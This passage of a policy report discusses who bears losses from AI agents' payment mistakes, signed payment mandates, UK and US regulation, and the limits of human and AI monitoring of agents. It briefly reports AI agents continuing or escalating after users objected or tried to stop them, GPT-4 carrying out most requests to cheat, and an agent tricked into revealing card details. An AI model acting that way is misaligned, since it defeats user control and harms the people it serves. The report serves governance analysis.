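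In the United States, Regulation E generally does not protect a consumer who was tricked into sending a transfer himself, but a credit card customer can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived.

The result changes in both countries if the fake shop tricks the AI agent into revealing Daniel's card details and then takes the £600 itself. Because the fraudster initiated the payment, it is unauthorised and Daniel can ask for a refund. The law treats the two cases differently because of who sent the final instruction, even though the deception and the loss may be almost identical.

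### What a signed mandate would prove

Daniel's argument about the £400 limit would be much easier if he could prove what he had set. Several companies have designed payment systems that record this. Google's is the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in which a "mandate" is a digitally signed record of what the customer allowed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes its original form, with an Intent Mandate for the customer's instruction and a Cart Mandate for the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes a later version with a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. If Daniel isn't present for the purchase, it works roughly as follows:

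1. Daniel sets his terms, for example a washing machine for no more than £400, and authorises the AI agent through "open" mandates. They are open because nobody has chosen a shop yet.
2. The AI agent chooses a machine. The shop draws up a checkout with the details of the order and signs it.
3. Software turns the signed checkout into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the order. The hash goes into "closed" Checkout and Payment Mandates, which either Daniel's credential or a key held by the AI agent's provider then signs.
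4. A company that looks after his payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a credential that works only within a limited scope.
5. The shop's payment processor takes the money, and the mandates and receipts form the evidence for any later dispute.

Each mandate also carries an expiry time, according to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026).

This would help Daniel most when the AI agent exceeds his limit. If the open mandate is for £400 and the closed one is for £600, the mismatch is good evidence of what went wrong, and the software should reject the payment before any money moves.

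A mandate is less useful when the agent misreads an instruction. If Daniel said that the machine must fit a 50 cm gap, and the AI agent turned this into "washing machine, up to £600" before he signed, the record would show that he approved the wrong terms. A mandate would also be of little help against the fake shop, because the shop's signature proves that it offered a washing machine but not that it had one to sell.

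It also matters who signed the closed mandates. A signature made with the provider's key shows that the provider's system treated the purchase as within Daniel's terms, but not that Daniel saw the purchase. His bank could cite the signature as evidence that he authorised the payment, while Daniel could cite it as a reason for the provider to compensate him.

The protocol doesn't settle who bears the loss. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out that the protocol's records are evidence of authorisation and of the user's intent, but do not define reimbursement or dispute resolution. That evidence can also be challenged. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes proof-of-concept attacks on such protocols, which were reported to the developers.

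The same paper describes a rival, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. This protocol uses payment tokens restricted by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry date. A token for £400 at one shop can't be used to pay £600 at another, even if the AI agent has misunderstood its instructions. Visa and Mastercard, which American Banker lists among the companies with AI agent schemes, also replace the card number with restricted tokens. These schemes have an advantage for Daniel because card networks already have chargeback. A Google mandate can also accompany a card payment, and the card rules would then govern the dispute.

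### What UK regulators told banks and technology firms

In October, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published a joint statement on personal AI agents, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The forum's members are the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators welcomed these agents but warned that the agents might "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". The regulators asked businesses to think about how a consumer gives an AI agent permission, who is responsible if something goes wrong, and how the consumer can put it right.

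The forum's later report on consumers and AI cites surveys that suggest why permission matters. In one, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another, 60% said they would stop using a shopping AI agent after a single mistake.

On 16 November the four regulators wrote to ministers about the same products (DRCF, 2026). They expect companies to meet legal requirements before launch and to check later changes against them, according to *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (Legal 500, 2026). Meta amended its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the ICO. The ICO is preparing guidance for spring 2027. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) writes for the ICO that people may not understand the risks of the permissions they give.

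The FCA followed on 24 November with *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for banks, technology providers and social media platforms. The Paypers reports that banks should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an AI agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create.

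The guidance does not say who would bear Daniel's £600 loss. But a bank's answer to the FCA's questions could affect a later dispute. If the bank openly accepts instructions from AI agents, it will struggle to argue that Daniel was negligent to connect one, but it will find it easier to show that he used an agreed procedure and so authorised the payment. A bank that accepts AI agents should therefore ask customers for a limit that its own systems can enforce.

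Some banks may prefer to refuse payments made by customers' AI agents. That would keep them out of disputes about misread instructions, but customers could respond by giving the agents their passwords, and the bank would then have no record of any limit the customer had set. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA as expecting firms to understand "the degree of autonomy those systems have", which is hard when an AI agent logs in as the customer.

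### Advice from outside the regulated perimeter

The FCA told technology companies that calling themselves technology providers doesn't put them outside the perimeter, the boundary around the activities that financial regulation covers. A company whose AI agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives regulated financial advice may need authorisation. Meta seems to have taken this seriously. Cyprus Mail reports that the UK version of Muse, unlike the American one, cannot see bank balances or give personalised financial guidance, and that Meta will connect it to UK banking services only after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs.

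A general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT or Claude can influence a payment from outside the regulatory perimeter. Suppose it tells Daniel, in general terms, that a type of investment is safe, and he moves £600 into it himself. He authorised the payment, his bank followed his instruction, and he normally can't take the tool's developer to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers know they have no recourse after acting on advice from such tools. About 26% trust the tools for financial advice, according to Mills.

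Mills recommended that the FCA consider whether the regulatory boundary is still in the right place (Lewis Silkin, 2026). He was blunter with the Financial Times, calling for the government to examine whether large language models should fall under the FCA's rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The Treasury's AI adoption plan of 14 July asked the FCA to review the guidance that these tools already give, according to *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), a commentary by the payments company GoCardless.

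Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs in October that the perimeter might eventually have to move, but that this was a question for society and Parliament, Legal 500 reports. In the meantime, the FCA wants AI providers to display clear disclaimers. These could raise the 40% figure, but they would not give customers any recourse.

### Who counts as a consumer's representative in the United States

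American regulators have considered who may deal with a bank on a consumer's behalf. A 2010 law gives consumers a right to their financial data and defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule requiring banks to share this data with companies the consumer had authorised, such as budgeting apps.

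In August 2025 the bureau reopened the rule and asked who could serve as a representative. One possibility was to limit the term to people and firms with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the consumer's interests first. Budgeting apps don't usually accept such a duty, and suppliers of AI agents may not either. Under that limit, a bank could refuse to give Daniel's AI agent his account data even if he had asked the bank to share it.

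The consultation closed on 21 October 2025 without settling the point, since the bureau had published questions and not a draft rule. Eight days later a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule until it had finished reconsidering it. Even a broad definition would have determined only whether an AI agent could obtain data, and Regulation E would still determine who bore the loss from a payment.

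### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

A shopping site may also object to an AI agent that a customer has authorised to shop there. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, claiming that it had ignored requests to stop. Amazon also claimed that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

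In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity from using its AI agent on Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing computers without authorisation. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. In the court's view, Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity itself, had "accessed" Amazon through the agent, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

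According to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place on 10 September. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, so Amazon can still pursue its case in the lower court. The ruling was also about computer-misuse law, and doesn't establish that a shop must accept every customer's AI agent.

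The reasoning could work against customers in a payment dispute. If a user accesses Amazon whenever his AI agent does, a bank could argue that he also makes any payment the agent makes, and has therefore authorised it and must bear the loss. The court did not decide this, and the meaning of "access" in one statute need not determine the meaning of "authority" in another. But a company that defends its AI agent as merely the user's tool makes it easier for the bank to argue this.

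### Who should reimburse the customer?

Banks object to paying for mistakes made by software they neither chose nor supplied. They can't see what Daniel asked for, so they can't tell whether the agent misread his instruction. UK Finance (2025) opposed premature rules on agentic AI and wanted supervisors to concentrate on "specific points of genuine uncertainty". Reimbursement seems to be one such point. In the related debate about fraud, UK Finance has long argued that technology companies should help to pay because so many scams begin on their platforms.

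GoCardless wants payments by AI agents to stay with regulated banks and payment firms, which must treat customers fairly and handle their complaints. It has a commercial interest in this because it collects payments directly from bank accounts and competes with cards. GoCardless explains whom Daniel should complain to, but not whether that firm should absorb a loss that the AI agent caused.

Consumer groups have generally wanted customers to be able to claim from their bank without first finding out who was at fault. Which?, the largest in the UK, made a formal complaint about transfer fraud in 2016 that helped bring about the current reimbursement rules. Respondents to the digital regulators took a similar view on AI. Lewis Silkin reports that they generally favoured sharing responsibility among the companies involved, with a simple way for consumers to complain.

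Technology companies have focused more on access and on what the user permitted. Perplexity presents its case against Amazon as a defence of people's right to choose their AI, and Google's protocol is mainly a way to prove what the user authorised. Neither Perplexity's argument nor Google's protocol requires the supplier of an AI agent to refund a mistaken purchase.

UK payment law contains a possible compromise. Customers can let a regulated company other than their bank send payments from their account. If one of those payments is unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first, and the other company must compensate the bank if that company was responsible. Parliament could apply the same arrangement to suppliers of AI agents and extend it to payments that exceed a limit the customer set. The customer would get the money back quickly, and the supplier would have a reason to keep its AI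 agent within the customer's limits.

Extending it to misread instructions would be riskier. A customer who regretted buying a £600 washing machine could claim he had asked for a narrower one. The bank would need a reliable record of his original words, and the supplier, which might have to pay, would probably keep that record.

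## Whether people can supervise decisions they have delegated

Every proposal for holding a bank, a manager or a customer accountable for an AI agent relies partly on a person noticing a bad decision in time to do something about it. That is difficult when the agent works faster than anyone can read. It is also difficult because most decisions are right, so a reviewer has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

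### What the law requires

Human oversight covers the ways people approve, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that they must also be able to override the system or stop it safely. Under a recital quoted by Mishcon de Reya, they also need the competence, training and authority to do the job.

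These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date covers uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the invented bank's AI agent even if the bank were in the EU, because the Act exempts fraud detection.

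Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. It requires a person to approve each decision only when the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must then normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. In the first two cases, the person can still request human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general ban but kept similar safeguards. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement".

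A bank therefore can't avoid these rules by having someone click "approve" on whatever the AI proposes. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision under Article 22 if lenders drew strongly on it. In the fraud queue, the rules would help a customer whose house purchase failed because the AI agent kept a hold in place. They would do less for the van buyer, because the AI agent did what she had asked.

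UK Finance told regulators that such requirements could be "fundamentally at odds" with AI agents, whose purpose is to decide without human input. It suggested that firms monitor outputs and outcomes instead of every step. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), also says organisations can add human judgement at several stages, including during design, during real-time monitoring and after a decision.

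### Twenty thousand decisions a day

Suppose the invented bank extends its AI agent to card payments, and the agent now makes 20,000 decisions a day. If 0.5% of them are wrong, that is 100 errors a day.

If people approved every decision and spent one minute on each, a day's decisions would take about 333 hours to review. The bank would need about 48 analysts working seven hours each, and would have little reason to use an AI agent. Each analyst would see 420 cases a day, of which about two would be wrong.

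A person who monitors the AI agent and can stop it faces a new decision every 4.3 seconds, day and night. She can't read them all, so she has to watch totals and alarms. She might notice that releases have doubled since lunch, but she has almost no chance of noticing one payment for a van.

Even when she notices a problem, she may be too late to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported incidents, includes cases in which AI agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. It also counts 42 cases in which intervention failed. In 25 of them, the AI agent continued or escalated after the user objected, and in 17 it carried on after the user tried to interrupt it. The study collected failures, so these numbers don't show how often a stop button works, and the bank should test its own.

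If an analyst instead reviews a random 2% sample the next day, reading the 400 cases takes just under seven hours. The sample will contain about two of the 100 errors, so the review won't help the other 98 customers. On roughly one day in eight, the sample will contain no errors.

A sample is better at measuring the error rate than at catching errors. If an update doubled the rate to 1%, the analyst would expect to find four errors a day in her sample instead of two. But she would find four or more on about one day in seven even if the rate had not changed, so one such day is weak evidence of a change. After a week she would have found about 28 errors instead of 14, which is hard to dismiss as chance, but by then the AI agent would have made 700 extra wrong decisions.

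All of this assumes that a reviewer recognises an error when she sees one.

### Professionals who knew that the AI was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to lend to or hire. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

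About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told both AI groups which system they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. They favoured women when they had no AI, showed no such preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the discriminatory AI.

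Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. So an overseer can reject an AI system's good advice too often and still adopt some of its bias.

The AI in this study was assistive, so the result applies best to an analyst who approves each decision, because she also sees a proposal before making up her mind. The result raises concern about Article 14, which relies partly on making overseers aware of bias. These professionals were plainly warned, and the warning made no visible difference to how far they followed the AI. They also had a financial reason to ignore it, since following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own choices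 did. In interviews, some said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and a real bank would put them under the same pressure.

In the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals had to choose someone every time. An analyst watching an AI agent can let a bad decision through by doing nothing, so the study can't show how people supervise an agent that has already acted. It recommends giving overseers data on their own performance and clear guidance on when to override, which would be useful both to people who make the choice themselves and to those who supervise an agent.

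### People who supervised AI agents

The largest experiment on approving an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent. The agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it used to ask for permission by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because even a perfect reviewer of the bank's AI agent would approve 99.5% of its decisions.

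Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

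Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with that check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, and the requests interrupted their main task, whereas reviewing cases is a fraud analyst's main task. The 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a bank's analysts would catch. The decline over a session is more worrying, because an analyst with 420 cases a day passes her fiftieth within the first hour.

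More experienced users seem less likely to approve each step. According to The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. Second-hand notes on that study at jc-aiwiki say the share passed 40% among the most experienced users, who also interrupted Claude Code more often, about 9% of the time against 5% for beginners. This may be a sensible switch from approving to monitoring, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

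Reviewing finished work is hard too. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a "silent" defect, which passed the automatic tests but broke a written requirement. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

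The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they resolved the defect than their confidence was. They spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Skilled programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. These last two groups are very small, but an obvious failure plausibly makes people more careful for a short time.

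This study did test an AI agent, and the study is fairly similar to the bank's sample review. If the bank's analysts did equally well, the 48 who approved every decision would stop about 40 of the 100 errors. The one analyst who read the sample would find fewer than one error a day.

Even that may be optimistic, because two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The bank's errors are rarer than that, so people checking for them may miss an even larger share.

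In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the work of an AI agent that browses the web. In the first study, 12 people gave the agent tasks such as working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the aquarium answer was wrong in ten of 12 attempts. The researchers then built a display to help people check the agent's work by setting out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed something.

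In these studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the AI agent had followed a reasonable process. The AI agent's handling of the van payment would also look reasonable, and a reviewer with one minute to check it might well approve it.

These are small studies in artificial settings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments in the field use artificial checking tasks and that researchers have only begun to study how people oversee AI at work. No study here tested fraud analysts who had supervised an AI agent for a year. Such analysts might do better than the participants in these studies because they know fraud, or worse because they are bored with the work.

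### Giving the instructions

People also supervise an AI agent through the instructions they give it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 13 experiments, which involved more than 8,000 people according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Participants privately saw die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers.

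People cheated more when reporting dice rolls if they didn't have to spell out the cheating. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine an exact rule for each roll, about half when they chose example data to train the machine, and only about 15% when they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

Banks don't usually instruct AI agents with a dial. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of them. Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. The 15% figure therefore applies only to vague goals, and the stakes were a few cents.

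The more useful finding for a bank is that human assistants carried out 42% of requests to cheat fully, although they earned more by complying, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93%. In a similar experiment about tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. The models are old and newer ones may refuse more, but a firm that replaces employees with software may lose people who would have objected. An analyst told to keep friction low might have asked whether that meant skipping checks. Adding a clear prohibition to the user's own instruction reduced the models' cheating most, so the product team could have added a sentence saying which checks the AI agent must never skip.

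### The responsibility gap

If people often can't spot errors in what they delegate, it may be unfair to blame them. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that we hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and can control it. With an ordinary machine, the maker meets those conditions, or the operator does once they have the manual. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour after it leaves the factory, in ways that neither can predict. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for them, so society must either stop using them or accept a gap in responsibility.

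One reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because somebody controls the choice to deploy an unpredictable system. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he could have stopped drinking. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility also takes several forms. We can ask people to explain themselves or put something right without first proving that they controlled the outcome.

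This reply works well for the bank's known error rate. A manager who approved an AI agent that makes 100 wrong decisions a day is responsible for accepting roughly that number, even if she could not have known which customers would be affected. The reply works less well if the developer's update creates a new kind of error that careful tests could not have revealed. In that case, the manager made a reasonable choice that turned out badly, and calling her responsible for the result adds little.

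Other philosophers accept that gaps can occur and try to prevent them by design. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved, and at least one person should understand both what it can do and her own moral responsibility for it. The invented bank has trouble meeting either condition, because its AI agent responded more to the wish for less friction than to the customer's interest in keeping her money, and no one person knew about the update, the stale score and the sentence about friction.

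A bank can at least act on the second condition. It could refuse to launch an AI agent until one named person can explain how the model, the instructions and the limits work together.

### The moral crumple zone

People still look for someone to blame when there is a gap in responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left confused pilots with an aircraft they had rarely flown by hand at that height.

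A later case is less one-sided. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against that kind of inattention.

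The bank could put an analyst in the same position by requiring her to approve every card payment, at one a minute. If she approved a payment she should have refused, the record would show her name and the time. She would have had the authority to refuse it, but not enough time to find a reason. The mistake could also have regulatory consequences for her, because UK conduct rules require ordinary bank staff, as well as senior managers, to act with due skill, care and diligence.

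The reviewer might say that her workload had made her over-rely on the AI, but that would be hard to prove. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that, for now, only expert testimony could establish that automation bias had occurred. The bank could help her by recording how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they refuse, but records showing that reviewers spent only 20 seconds on each case would also be evidence against the bank.

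The UK's senior managers' rules place blame on senior managers, which is better than leaving it with the analyst. But a manager could also be blamed for things she cannot fully control. Mills, quoted by Slaughter and May, writes that individuals remain accountable even where parts of a model's behaviour "sit outside their direct control". The manager has some protection from the reasonable steps test, while an analyst depends more on whether the regulator or her employer asks what she could realistically have done in a minute.

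### What strict liability would leave unanswered

Holding the firm strictly liable seems to avoid these problems, because nobody has to pretend that the analyst was in control. It does settle who pays. The UK's reimbursement rules for transfer fraud probably already do that for most of the van buyer's loss.

A customer who gets a refund might still want to know why the AI agent released her money. Refunding her quickly may make an explanation less likely, because the bank can then close the file. Investigating one £8,000 loss properly could cost more than £8,000. The bank would have a better reason to investigate if the AI agent had made the same mistake with 99 other customers that day and someone noticed the connection.

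Strict liability also doesn't settle whether anyone deserves blame. The bank's payment doesn't excuse a manager who ignored warnings. If everybody took proper care, there may be no one to blame, and firing an analyst wouldn't change that. A bank that pays out large sums might look harder for an employee to punish.

So strict liability removes the financial part of the gap. The duty to explain needs a separate rule, which could require the bank to investigate any group of similar errors and tell the affected customers what it found, without having to identify a culprit.

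### AI systems that monitor other AI systems

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an AI agent's errors by reviewing its outputs, and that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions to test. Supervision therefore has to happen while the agent works. The Financial Stability Board's answer to the problem of scale is to let other AI systems do some of this supervision. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the international body of securities regulators also reports that some of its members are experimenting with "AI as a judge".

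At the invented bank, a monitoring system could read all 20,000 decisions. If it flagged 89 of the 100 wrong ones, the rate in Anthropic's test, and mistakenly flagged 1% of the 19,900 correct ones, analysts would get 288 cases. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 48 hours of work, so the bank would need about seven people instead of 48. Nearly a third of the cases would contain a real error, which would give the analysts more reason to look carefully.

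The 89% figure is probably much too high for fraud. Anthropic's check had to recognise clearly dangerous commands, whereas the AI agent's handling of the van payment was ambiguous. A monitor that checked whether the agent had stayed within its permissions would not have flagged it. A monitor that relied on the same stale risk score, or the same underlying model, might have missed the risk just as easily as the agent did.

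A human reviewer doesn't necessarily catch what an automated check misses. In Anthropic's experiment, the check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they did worse where the check had failed.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a team of AI agents on laboratory experiments. The AI agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. In three experiments, the person detected between 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of AI agents. That share is small, but it included some errors that the AI agents were poorly placed to notice. A fraud analyst might similarly notice that it makes little sense for a buyer to pay for a van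 she has never seen.

It may be better to ask people for fewer, larger decisions. The Asian Banker describes a bank whose AI agent proposes rules for detecting fraud, in a system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day. Analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect, but not every payment the rule affects. This approach fits how people use Claude Code. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some rejections are surely matters of taste, but people do seem to read the plans.

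The bank would still answer for the monitor, as it does for the AI agent. The monitor needs an owner, preferably someone who doesn't also own the AI agent and isn't judged on how quickly the agent clears the queue. If one supplier sells both systems, the bank should do its own testing of the monitor, because the supplier has an interest in reporting few errors. Every week, the bank could run old cases with known mistakes through the monitor and count how many mistakes it finds, and the same test would work on the analysts.

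Adding a second monitor to watch the first wouldn't change who is accountable. Someone at the bank still has to decide how many genuine payments the monitor may delay to stop a single fraudulent one. If the bank keeps the supplier's default setting, it has made that decision without anyone thinking about it.

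## Whether an AI agent's act can be traced to the person who authorised it

Before a bank can hold anyone accountable for what an AI agent did, it has to find out who gave the agent its authority. Mills warns that accountability gets harder to trace as AI systems become more autonomous, especially when models change and firms rely on outside AI agents. In the van case, the head of fraud operations set the £10,000 limit, engineers connected the agent to the bank's systems, and the product team wrote the line about friction. If nobody recorded those decisions at the time, the bank would have to reconstruct them from emails and memory.

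Banks dealt with much of this problem long ago for human staff. A lending manager might be allowed to approve loans of up to £50,000. The bank keeps a list of such limits, so anyone who questions a loan can look up who signed it and whether that person had the authority to do so. Firms are now adapting these methods to AI agents.

### Owners, registers and signing limits

The first step is to name an owner. In its July 2026 response to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase listed eight practices for governing AI agents, including having identifiable people own each system, its approved use and its controls. In the UK, Mondaq advises firms that the FCA will expect them to explain who oversees AI models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. These may be two different people. If an owner changes jobs and nobody replaces her, the agent keeps running unsupervised. The bank could make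 the agent's permissions lapse when its owner leaves.

The owner's name goes in a register. The FCA encourages firms to keep one for their AI agents, as Lewis Silkin report. Stephen T, a fraud specialist who answered the FSB's consultation in a personal capacity, wanted registers to include each AI agent's financial authority and whether it can pass work to others. The invented bank's entry might look like this:

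| Register entry | The fraud AI agent |
|---|---|
| Identity | Its own login, which no employee shares |
| Owner | Head of fraud operations |
| Purpose | Release or keep held payments |
| Financial authority | £10,000 a payment, £2 million a day |
| Power to delegate | None |
| Versions | Current model and instructions, with the date of each change |
| Expiry | Six months after the last approval |

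If the engineers had connected the AI agent through an analyst's account instead of giving it a separate login, the log would show her name beside thousands of payment releases she never saw. JPMorgan Chase wants its records to distinguish what an AI agent did from what a person or ordinary software did.

An AI agent works much faster than an employee with a signing limit, so its entry includes a daily total as well as a limit on each payment. The bank must also protect the limits themselves, because anyone who can quietly change £10,000 to £100,000 has more power than the AI agent. Stephen T wants such changes to be as easy to detect as a breach of the limit.

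Banks also separate the person who proposes a transaction from the person who approves it. Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson hid losses that reached £827 million. He ran both the trading desk in Singapore and the office that recorded its trades. By the same logic, an AI agent that proposes a new payee shouldn't approve that payee, and neither should a copy of the agent.

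Finally, the bank needs logs. JPMorgan Chase recommends records that show who authorised an important action, within what scope, and how authority passed from one AI agent to another. Stephen T adds that, to be good evidence, such a record should identify the AI agent and its principal, reveal any tampering, and carry an accurate time. It should also agree with the other parties' records, and someone other than the supplier should be able to verify it. The time could be decisive in the van case. If only the developer knows exactly when its update took effect, the bank can't show whether the payment came before or after it.

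This evidence shows what firms intend to do more than what they have been seen to do. JPMorgan Chase described a framework it is "building today" and conceded that many of the practices are still at an early stage across the industry. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself. JPMorgan Chase has therefore not yet had to use its list to explain a bad trade that an AI agent chose.

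The FCA's October examples have a firmer basis, since they draw on its supervision of firms and on tests in its AI Lab. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they also draw on an online survey that asked firms what they thought was working well. The examples are illustrations, so they don't show how many firms have an accurate register. The FCA's criticisms may be more informative. National Law Review reports that firms without a structured approach to testing and approval had gaps in their documentation and were harder to audit. The Paypers adds that the FCA thinks many firms still invest too little in governance.

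### Signing a grant of authority

A register works inside one bank, where everyone trusts the bank's records. It is less useful when an AI agent deals with another company or passes part of its work to other AI agents, called sub-agents. For those cases, researchers have proposed authenticated delegation, in which a digital signature shows who gave the AI agent its authority. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing any term of the authorisation makes the signature invalid.

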